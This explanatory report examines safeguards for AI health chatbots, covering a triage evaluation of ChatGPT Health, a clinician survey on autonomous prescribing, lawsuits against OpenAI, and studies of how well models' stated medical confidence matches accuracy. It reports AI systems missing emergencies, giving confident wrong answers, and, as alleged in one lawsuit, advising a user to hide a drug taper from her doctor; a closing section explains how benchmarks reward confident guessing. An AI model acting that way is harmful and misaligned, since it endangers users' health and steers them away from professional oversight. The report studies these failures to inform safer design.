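People ask a chatbot about a medicine because they don't know the answer, which also makes it hard for them to judge the reply. Someone with chest discomfort may notice that an answer ignored their age, but someone coming off a drug probably won't notice that the suggested schedule is twice as fast as it should be, since a bad schedule looks much like a good one. In Shekar and colleagues' experiments, the lay readers who rated low-accuracy answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers may have read carefully but had nothing to compare them with.

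On this view, people with the relevant expertise should be responsible for the safeguards. Developers improve the model's accuracy and have outside experts test it before release. When its confidence is too low, the system declines to answer or refers the case to a human professional. Regulators set the standards and can take a product off the market. Users then don't need to check the answers themselves, just as patients don't measure the dose in a tablet before swallowing it.

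Abstention can remove more errors than users' checks do, but it also withholds correct answers. Suppose a chatbot would give 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and it withholds the 100 it rates least likely to be correct. If 12 of the errors are among those 100, users see 900 answers with 8 errors, and the error rate falls from 2% to 0.9%. The other 88 withheld answers were correct, and escalation makes up for their loss only if a professional is available to take over the case.

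### What prescribers want from an AI that acts alone

A survey of prescribers gives some idea of where experts would put safeguards. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians about AI agents that issue prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. Three quarters were physicians and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Support for such agents was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs, and it reached 23.5% only for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

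The survey then described a mechanism that halts the agent and sends the case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold. Of the clinicians, 67.4% chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit AI to prescribe without this mechanism. They also rated the safety of two agents against one that never escalates, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". The agent with calibrated confidence averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. So they considered a badly calibrated mechanism more dangerous than none, perhaps because it gives everyone a reason to stop watching the agent.

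The clinicians also read two cases that the agent had escalated. In one, several treatments were reasonable and research did not clearly favour any of them (aleatoric uncertainty). For this case, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options and 15.3% wanted the agent to abstain and show only the clinical data. In the other, the agent had seen too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty), and 46.9% wanted it to abstain while 36.9% wanted the summary. Some respondents wrote that they would like both.

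The preference for a summary of options carries over fairly easily to consumer chatbots. If an antacid and omeprazole are both reasonable for a week of heartburn, the chatbot can say so and let the user pick. Abstention is harder to carry over, because a clinician who gets no recommendation still has the patient's record and years of training, while a user at home has only the symptom. Abstention is safe for that user only if the chatbot also directs them to other help, such as a pharmacist or a nurse's phone line.

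These are opinions about a hypothetical product, mostly from one university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues think the sample probably leans against AI. Prescribers also have a professional interest in who gets to prescribe. Only 5.3% of respondents would let AI developers choose the threshold, while 59.5% preferred a regulator, clinical board or similar body. LaRocco and colleagues accept that a system meeting all the conditions would hardly be autonomous, and they count this in the conditions' favour.

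### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The first independent safety evaluation appeared in late February. By then OpenAI had reported that about 40 million people a day were using the tool, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from Mount Sinai, a New York medical school and hospital group. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues there wanted to know whether ChatGPT Health would tell people with real emergencies to go to hospital.

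The researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 specialties, from complaints people can treat at home to emergencies. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, for a total of 960 interactions. The versions varied the patient's race and gender, obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone played down the symptoms.

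The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the physicians did, and over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases. Some summaries instead give figures of 48% and 35%, which seem to be the shares of each group that the tool got right. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. The cases it missed included diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) and the early stages of respiratory failure.

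Playing down the symptoms made a shift towards less urgent care much more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7 in epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). If 5% of answers would otherwise have shifted, for example, that ratio would raise the share to about 38%. This is worrying because people at home, or their relatives, often play symptoms down.

The 52% applies to a set of written cases, not to the real emergencies people bring to ChatGPT Health. Nobody knows how closely those cases resemble what people type in. The test also covered a single point in time, and OpenAI has had most of a year to improve the product. But the test shows that a company can release a health tool to millions of people before any outsider has measured how often the tool misses an emergency, which is what the critics most want to change.

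One of the asthma cases also supports using other safeguards. ChatGPT Health's explanation identified early warning signs of respiratory failure, but it still advised waiting. A careful reader could have rejected that advice, but only if they knew what the signs meant. A fixed rule outside the model could catch such errors more reliably by blocking any answer that mentions these signs and recommends waiting.

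Built-in safeguards can also fail. ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct people at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. Ramaswamy's team found that the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. Users can't tell when an alert has failed to appear, so safeguards like this need regular outside testing.

### What American regulators cover

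The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that performs a medical function, but not the practice of medicine. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from the device rules if, among other conditions, it serves health professionals who can review the basis for its advice. A chatbot for the public doesn't fit that exemption, but whether a product counts as a device depends heavily on its stated purpose, so the developer can present the chatbot as a source of general information. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

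LaRocco and colleagues report that FDA draft guidance in January 2025 still assumed a human would interpret the AI's output and make the clinical decision. New guidance in January 2026 distinguished more clearly between decision-support software that counts as a device and software that does not, and it treated autonomous agents as regulated. The FDA had cleared no autonomous prescribing service when they wrote. A bill in Congress, H.R. 238, would let AI qualify as a prescriber with state or FDA authorisation, and Utah is already running a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. An AI that renews a prescription therefore gets more official attention than a chatbot that suggests stopping one, although stopping a drug can be more dangerous than renewing it.

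Regulators have drawn a different line for AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents relevant to scribes and found that the question of whether a scribe is a medical device changes once it summarises instead of transcribing, because summarising involves interpretation. By that standard, a chatbot that ranks the causes of someone's chest pain should attract at least as much scrutiny as a scribe that summarises.

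Supporters of regulation can also point to AI apps that analyse photos for skin cancer. Tanatarova mentions a Northwestern Medicine study of ten such apps, none of which met the benchmarks for identifying concerning lesions. Most lay users could not have found that out, whatever confidence the app displayed.

### Whether marks shift the blame

A mark of uncertainty can protect the developer as well as the user. If an answer ends with "moderately sure, ask a pharmacist" and the user takes the drug without asking, the developer can point to the warning. Critics object that this shifts responsibility to the user, who knows the least and has the most to lose. In American product liability law, an adequate warning can defeat a claim that the maker failed to warn, but it generally doesn't excuse a dangerous design if a safer one was practical.

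LaRocco and colleagues found some evidence that showing uncertainty shifts blame toward clinicians, as the critics fear. Their survey asked clinicians to rate responsibility, from 0 to 5, after a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed. When the AI had escalated the case and a clinician had agreed with its choice, respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible if the AI had reported low confidence rather than high confidence (a difference of 0.16). They gave the patient the least responsibility in every scenario, even though the patient had consented to the AI. These clinicians would therefore disagree with a developer who relied on marks to pass responsibility to patients.

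Atiku describes a similar problem among professionals. Official guidance on AI scribes makes the clinician's review the central safeguard, so the AI's text is only a draft until a clinician approves it. But the guidance does not define the support clinicians need to catch invented or missing details, and Atiku recommends protected time for this review. If health services haven't settled how to support trained staff, telling home users to "verify important information" probably helps them very little.

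Several lawsuits filed against OpenAI in 2026 raise the question of who is responsible. The claims below are the plaintiffs' allegations and do not establish what caused the harm.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT, running the older GPT-4o model, at first told him when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider, but gave fewer such disclaimers as his conversations grew longer. According to the complaint, it diagnosed him with a disorder of the nervous system and encouraged him to stay in a recliner. In July 2025 he asked about tenderness in his groin, which ChatGPT allegedly called "not something dangerous". Hours later he nearly died of blood clots in both lungs. The complaint says his doctors thought immobility had probably caused them.

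The other case concerns Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after reducing her anti-seizure drug, lamotrigine. Her parents sued OpenAI in a California state court in October, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule to take her off the drug over about 25 days, later sped it up, treated her symptoms as part of recovery, and at one point advised her not to tell her doctor about the plan. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) cites a New York Times report that she asked ChatGPT about tapering at least 158 times. In the logs, ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not.

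Missing labels alone don't seem to explain either case. If the logs are as reported, Wan repeatedly raised her concerns with the same system that had written the schedule. She would have had to weigh a note of doubt in one reply against many reassuring ones. Had the chatbot refused to plan her withdrawal from an anti-seizure drug and sent her to her neurologist, her safety would have depended much less on her own judgement. People who favour equipping the user can answer that an independent check was the step most likely to help. Naheed Ali, the physician Tanatarova interviewed, says people should never use AI to stop or change a medicine without speaking to a pharmacist or doctor. But if the chatbot advised the user to hide the plan from her doctor, as the suit alleges, it steered her away from that check.

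The plaintiffs mostly want changes to the product. Winters is asking for damages and for a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent auditors consider it safe, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. His lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician. A suit over a fatal overdose alleges both defective design and failure to warn, and also seeks a pause in OpenAI's healthcare products, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Better uncertainty marks would help somewhat with the alleged failure to warn, but much less with the alleged design defects.

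Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also sued OpenAI in October. The state accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, amid reports of harmful responses that include false medical advice (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). The case is mainly about children, so it is a poor guide to how a court would treat an adult's question about heartburn. But if states can sue over missing warnings, developers have a legal reason to add them, whether or not the warnings help users.

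### The case for a plain answer

People who favour plain answers have in mind a user who has symptoms tonight, can't see a doctor this week and needs to know what to do. "Take an antacid, and call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm" gives that person a plan. If the chatbot surrounds it with several paragraphs on confidence, alternatives and evidence, some readers will miss the plan, and others will decide that the advice is a guess.

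Advice to check with a doctor is also harder for some users to follow than others. A well-insured patient may only need to make a phone call. KFF found that lower-income adults were more likely to cite cost and access barriers as a reason for turning to social media or AI, and they may not have been able to see a doctor at all. Even the Winters complaint supports part of this argument. It describes a man whose doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms before he turned to ChatGPT, and advice to see another doctor might not have seemed much help to him.

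In the ChatGPT Health test, the tool over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, recommending more urgent care than the physicians thought necessary. For a real patient, that could mean losing a day's pay, getting a medical bill and spending a night worrying. Making every answer more cautious might reduce missed emergencies, but it would probably increase unnecessary visits.

The same test is also a problem for the plain-answer view, which assumes the model is accurate. If the patient has ketoacidosis, a blunt instruction to wait 24 hours is worse than a hedged one. A model can also answer a question accurately but miss the problem behind it. In Ali's example, a user types that they are tired all the time and asks which supplements help. They will probably get a list of iron, B12 and vitamin D, with no suggestion to consider thyroid trouble, anaemia, sleep apnoea or depression. A plain answer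 could include that suggestion, but it would then be starting to list alternatives.

### Counting the right answers that users reject

The plain-answer view is at its most persuasive in a simple calculation. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong and 980 are right. Marks also make people doubt right answers, and suppose that this leads users to reject 3% of them:

980 × 0.03 ≈ 29 right answers lost

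With the starting values from the formula, s × c × d is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.18. So the marks catch fewer than four errors:

20 × 0.18 = 3.6 errors caught

Users lose about eight right answers for every error they catch. If every answer mattered equally, the designer should remove the marks.

The 3% is invented but not extreme. It would result if the system wrongly marked 30% of its right answers and users rejected one in ten of those. The table changes one value at a time. Its last column gives the break-even point, which is how many times more a caught error must matter than a lost right answer for the marks to be worthwhile.

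| Case | Right answers lost | Errors caught | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 29.4 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| Weaker model (100 wrong answers) | 27.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 |
| Better model (5 wrong answers) | 29.9 | 0.9 | 33 |
| Most users check marked errors (c = 0.9) | 29.4 | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| System marks only 5% of right answers | 4.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The better model should worry supporters of uncertainty marks, because as accuracy improves there are fewer errors to catch, but the marks still put people off right answers at the same rate. To remain worthwhile, marks would have to appear less often on right answers as the model improved.

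The conclusion can change when the stakes are unequal. In the chest case, a person who wrongly doubts "this is reflux" may lose a morning and a doctor's fee, while a person who rightly doubts it may survive a heart attack. Most people would put the ratio of the second stake to the first far above 8.2, so the marks are worth having. For advice about spicy food, the ratio is probably close to 1, so the marks aren't worth having.

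But the stakes can also be a reason not to use marks, because some of the right answers are instructions to go to hospital. Suppose that 30 of the 980 right answers are of this kind and 10 of the 20 errors are missed emergencies. At the same rates, marks help users catch 1.8 of the missed emergencies (10 × 0.18) but make them reject 0.9 correct instructions to get urgent care (30 × 0.03), which cancels half of the benefit for emergencies. A designer can avoid most of this loss by putting uncertainty marks on reassurance and leaving them off urgent instructions such as "Call an ambulance now".

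The calculation also treats every rejected answer as lost, which makes the design look worse than it is. Someone who doubts an answer but hears the same advice from a pharmacist has lost ten minutes, while someone with nobody to ask may do nothing at all. The harm from a mark therefore depends partly on the user's access to care, and it is likely to be greatest for the people who rely on chatbots most.

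### Combining the safeguards

Supporters of uncertainty marks and prompts to check reply that developers can combine them with these other safeguards. They add that escalation also needs a confidence estimate, which the system compares with a threshold to decide which cases go to a human. If the estimate is unreliable, the system will send trivial cases to clinicians and keep some dangerous ones. Critics who reject uncertainty marks because models' confidence estimates are unreliable therefore face the same problem with escalation and abstention.

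Critics fairly respond that a gate requires less of the signal than a display does. Experts can choose one threshold for a gate, test it on thousands of cases and adjust it, and the user never has to interpret a number. A display must be accurate and also make sense to a frightened user.

However, the number of clinicians limits how many cases a system can escalate. If 40 million people a day each asked one question and the system escalated 1% of the questions, clinicians would receive 400,000 cases a day. At ten minutes each, that is full-time work for more than 8,000 people every day of the week. Any service of that size would have to set its threshold partly by how many staff it had. With few staff, the threshold would have to be low, so some doubtful cases would fall above it and stay with the user.

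A system that combined the three views might therefore treat answers differently according to the kind of doubt and the stakes:

- If the symptoms could be an emergency, it gives one plain instruction with no uncertainty mark.
- If a fact from the user could change the advice, it asks for that fact first.
- If several options are reasonable, it shows them briefly, as most of the prescribers preferred for aleatoric uncertainty.
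- If the model lacks the medical knowledge, it abstains and directs the user to a pharmacist, a nurse or a doctor.
- If it is confident and little is at stake, it just answers.

Most of this sorting relies on the system's own confidence estimate. If a model were wrong about ketoacidosis but its confidence estimate were high, it would treat the case as routine and give the user a plain, confident instruction to wait.

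## Can the AI's stated confidence be trusted?

Uncertainty marks, abstention and escalation all fail when the system is confident in a wrong answer. How often this happens depends on the model, the kind of question and how the system estimates its confidence. In studies published in 2026, the best models' stated confidence came within about six percentage points of their actual accuracy on medical exam questions. It was much less accurate on medical images. Evidence is scarcest for the vague, incomplete questions people type at home.

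### How a system arrives at a figure

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Software can turn these probabilities into a confidence figure. For a multiple-choice question, it compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the model picks one. For a written answer, it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Long answers then score very low, so the software often corrects for length. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and taking the tenth root brings this back to 0.9.

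Word probabilities measure how likely the model was to write those particular words, not how likely the claim is to be true. The model divides probability between "acid reflux" and "stomach acid coming up", which mean the same thing, so each phrase looks less certain than the claim they share. Developers also don't always release the probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not get them for GPT-5.

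A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question, then showed them the answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. Any user can do the same. But the model generates this score as text, and nothing forces it to match the underlying probabilities. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the right option from exam questions, a small Llama model stated 97% confidence on average, while its token probabilities averaged 28%. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also cites evidence that chat models rate an answer as more certain when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

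The software can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran each of 94 cases 20 times in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*. If 18 of the 20 runs give the same diagnosis, the confidence is 90%.

Counting is harder when the answers are free text, because two runs rarely use the same words. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. If p is the share of answers in each group, the spread is:

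**H = −Σ p × log₂ p**

Suppose a model answers the question about burning chest discomfort ten times, and eight answers mean reflux while two mean angina. Grouped by meaning, the answers have an entropy of 0.72 bits, compared with zero if all ten meant the same thing. If all ten were worded differently and the software compared only the wording, the entropy would be 3.32 bits, wrongly suggesting that the model was completely uncertain.

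Agreement between repeated answers shows how stable an answer is, so it can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the user never mentioned that the discomfort comes on while climbing stairs, the model may answer reflux in all ten runs. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that on hard clinical problems, repeated answers from o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models agreed far more often than they were right. Repetition is also slow. In Han and colleagues' test, GPT-5 needed 71 seconds of processing for one answer and about 29 minutes for 20. About ten runs were enough for a stable estimate, and a developer could run them in parallel, but each question would still cost roughly ten times as much.

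Conformal prediction builds on a score such as these probabilities and returns a set of answers instead of a percentage. A developer who wants the set to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time could proceed like this:

1. Collect 99 past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. Record the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis in each case.
3. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and use the 90th as the cut-off. Say it is 4%.
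4. For each new user, list every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 4%.

The guarantee comes from the ranking. If the new case is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, and 90 of those places are above the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly off, but the lists get longer.

But the guarantee is an average across all users, so it may not hold for each kind of user. Of 1,000 people with a burning feeling in the chest, perhaps 30 have a heart problem. If the system's lists left out heart problems for all 30 but included the right diagnosis for the other 970, its coverage would still be 97%. A developer can set a separate cut-off for each condition, but needs enough past cases of each one to do so. The guarantee also fails if the past cases came from hospital records and the new ones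 come from people typing on their phones.

### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, researchers usually sort a model's answers into ten bins by stated confidence. For each bin, they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

For example, a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 54 (90%) are right, and 40 answers at 70% confidence, of which 24 (60%) are right. The gaps are 5 and 10 points:

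0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07

The stated confidence is off by seven points on average. The expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that was always right and always said "90%" would have an ECE of 0.10, which is a counterexample to Boie and colleagues' claim that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten.

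For each answer, the Brier score takes the stated confidence, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squares the result. It then averages these squares over all answers. A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum being averaged, while a wrong one adds 0.81. Lower is better for both measures.

A system can have a perfect ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. If a system is right 80% of the time and gives 80% confidence for every answer, its confidence matches its accuracy, but it lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table compares the system that always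 gives 80% with another that is also right 80% of the time but gives 95% when it is right and 20% when it is wrong.

| Measure | Always says "80%" | Says "95%" or "20%" |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The ECE favours the useless system, and something similar happens with real models. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, to state its confidence better. On one set of questions about medical images, a rival method called SteerConf had a much lower ECE than their method (0.050 against 0.184) because it kept its confidence figures close to the model's average accuracy. But SteerConf's AUROC was also lower (0.693 against 0.926), so a designer who looked only at calibration would have chosen the method that was worse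 at finding errors.

The cost of poor discrimination is easy to work out. Take 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong, and two systems that each mark 20 answers as doubtful. One system's marks contain 8 of the errors. The other's contain only 2, which is what marking 20 answers at random would achieve. Suppose that users check every marked answer and find three quarters of the errors in them. With the better signal they find 6 errors, and 4 remain. With the worse one they find 1.5, and 8.5 remain. They have made 20 checks in both cases. (In the errors-remaining formula, this is the effect of s falling from 0.8 to 0.2.)

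Both systems would be perfectly calibrated if the better one showed 60% confidence on its marked answers and 97.5% on the rest, and the other showed 90% on every answer. Their AUROCs would then be 0.83 and 0.50, respectively.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC, which measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, less useful than calibration once a model is in use, because it doesn't show whether the scores match the model's actual accuracy. For uncertainty marks, AUROC seems more useful. If answers given at "95%" confidence turn out to be right 80% of the time, the developer can display 80% instead, but relabelling won't help if right and wrong answers get the same score.

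### Results on exam questions

Boie and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 questions each from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical exam questions, using 100 from each of 20 specialties. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 91.1%, with an ECE of 0.063. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate, at 88.6%, but had the lowest ECE, 0.060. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, at 90.4%, but its ECE was 0.094 because it was overconfident. GPT-4o had the highest ECE, 0.127.

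Calibration varied more by specialty than among the leading models. Averaged across models, the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) was 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Some of this difference may be noise, since 100 questions spread over ten bins leave few in each. Boie and colleagues also did not control for question difficulty. Even so, a low average error for a whole model can hide subjects where its confidence is much too high.

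Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 questions from the same collection. GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.9%. Of all its answers, 17.2% were wrong, but only 3.4% were both wrong and stated with high confidence, which the study defines as above 80%. Flagging every answer with a stated confidence of 80% or lower would therefore have caught about four fifths of GPT-5's errors. It would have caught only about a sixth of GPT-4o's errors, because 21.6% of GPT-4o's answers were wrong and 18.0% were wrong with high confidence. But GPT-5's average confidence was so close to 80% that many of its right answers would probably have been flagged too.

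Older and smaller models did far worse. Mistral-7B was right half the time, but its stated confidence was 99%. On 2,487 US exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that word probabilities gave better Brier scores than stated confidence for every model. However, GPT-4o's score improved only from 0.10 to 0.09, and small models remained poorly calibrated with either method.

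The most encouraging result is for a newer model, GPT-5.5. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested it on 1,373 questions, some of which had no right option or no answer. It was right 84.9% of the time and stated 91.2% confidence, with an ECE of 0.062 and an AUROC of 0.819. That AUROC is close to that of the better of the two marking systems above. A much smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 0.582, barely above chance. But GPT-5.5's average confidence was still high when it was wrong.

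### Recognising a question it can't answer

Exam questions normally have a right answer and include all the facts needed to reach it. People at home leave facts out, so a trustworthy system also has to detect when it has too little information to answer.

In the first of two tests, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added notes to the questions, such as a warning that some clinical details might be missing. The models' stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-5's fell from 80.9% to 79.8% under the strongest warning. The researchers treat this as a failure, but the warnings were untrue. The questions contained the same details as before and the models answered them about as well, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

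The other test had more worrying results. It replaced the right option with one stating that there was insufficient information to determine the answer. GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. Otherwise, both picked an option that had to be wrong. The replacement option wasn't quite accurate, since only the right answer was missing and not the facts, and this may have made the models less likely to choose it. GPT-5's confidence dropped noticeably, from 81% to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. GPT-5 usually answered when it should have declined, but a confidence threshold could have stopped most of those answers before they reached a user.

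In *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, GPT-5.5 recognised 67.8% of the questions where the right option was missing and 56.2% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 19.1% and 25.9% for GPT-4.1-nano. The tests differ too much to show how far GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5, but they do show that a model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still miss more than four in ten unanswerable questions.

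Neither test removes a fact from the patient's story, even though missing facts are the most common problem at home. A test closer to home use would delete the mention of discomfort on the stairs from a description of angina, then check whether the model's confidence drops or it asks about exertion.

### Medical images

Stated confidence is much less reliable when people upload scans and photos. The table uses each model's first answer and the confidence it stated with that answer.

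| Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 exam questions (Boie and colleagues) | 91.1% | 0.063 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,000 exam questions (Boie and colleagues) | 88.6% | 0.060 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,373 exam questions (*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*) | 84.9% | 0.062 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5 | 94 ultrasound cases (Han and colleagues) | 67.0% | 0.176 | 0.719 |
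| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 ultrasound cases (Han and colleagues) | 48.9% | 0.340 | 0.706 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94 ultrasound cases (Han and colleagues) | 74.5% | 0.208 | 0.532 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated model on exam text, but on ultrasound its confidence was off by 34 points. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate on ultrasound, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. With 94 cases, the estimates are imprecise (GPT-5's expected calibration error could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.28), but the drop in calibration from text to images is too large to be only noise. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's confidence will be reliable on one kind of question because it was reliable on another.

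Han and colleagues combined the two methods by multiplying the share of the 20 runs that chose a diagnosis by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 16 of 20 runs chose reflux with an average confidence of 85%, reflux would score 0.8 × 85, or 68. The combined score raised Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC from 0.532 to 0.826. Most of that gain came from agreement between runs, which scored 0.790 alone. The combined score did not help Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose first stated confidence discriminated slightly better. Han and colleagues devised the combined score after seeing their data, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

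Changing the prompt doesn't seem to make a model's stated confidence more reliable, though it takes less computation than running the model 20 times. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared prompting strategies for small models on questions about medical images and found none that consistently improved calibration. Asking the model to reason step by step made little or no difference. Repeated sampling again did better than asking the model how confident it was.

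Stated confidence seems to be unreliable on images because it stays high as the questions get harder. Before Senoglu and colleagues trained it, MedGemma-4B scored 70%, 46% and 24% on three increasingly difficult sets of questions, while its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.146 to 0.445 and then 0.656. If the model was overconfident throughout, as seems likely, its average stated confidence was roughly 85% to 90% on all three sets.

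RadLE 2.0, a test from Ashoka University in India, covers more recent models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it gave 16 models 200 radiology cases and let them answer "I don't know", which scores zero. Higher confidence increases both the points gained for a right answer and the points lost for a wrong one. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists, so much of the gap in points comes from confident mistakes. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

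Patients are most likely to encounter misplaced confidence when a chatbot explains a radiology report. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found that models stated high confidence in 88.4% of their worst-rated answers. The rate was 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the models tested, both of which are now old.

### Hedging words

Most chatbots express doubt in words, if at all, and in 2023 they seldom did. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions covering many subjects. When the prompt did not mention confidence, at most 5% of answers did. When prompts asked for it, the models tended to express certainty more often than doubt. Confident answers were right more often than hedged ones (53% compared with 32%), but nearly half were still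 wrong, so users could not safely take "I'm certain" literally.

Models now hedge more readily when asked to, but it is unclear whether a given model uses a word like "probably" consistently. If it does, a designer could translate the word even if the model uses it differently from people. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. For each sentence containing a hedge, they generated further answers to the same question and counted how many contradicted the sentence. If the further answers contradict a model's "probably" sentences 15% of the time on average, that model's "probably" stands for 85% internal confidence.

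Liu and Cohan found that the meaning of hedging words was fairly stable within one dataset. GPT-5's hedges were off by an average of 11 points on new questions from the same dataset, but by 26 points on questions from a different one. A table that converts hedges into probabilities might therefore be badly wrong for questions about medicines if it was built from exam questions. Internal confidence was also much the same across different hedges, often even for "perhaps" and "very likely".

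Models seemed to rank their words in a consistent order across datasets, but for many this was mostly because sentences without a hedge ranked highest. When those sentences were excluded, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these models, whether an answer contains a hedge is more informative than which hedge it uses. This favours an uncertainty mark with two or three levels over a finely graded vocabulary. Even this result is limited, because the study compared the words with the model's own consistency, not with whether its answers were true.

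### Why training can reward confident guessing

Developers judge models largely by benchmarks, and most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense credit this observation to Kalai and colleagues (2025). Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it declines to answer those 30, but 77.5 on average if it guesses, which ranks it above a more honest model. If benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lower its average score to 55.

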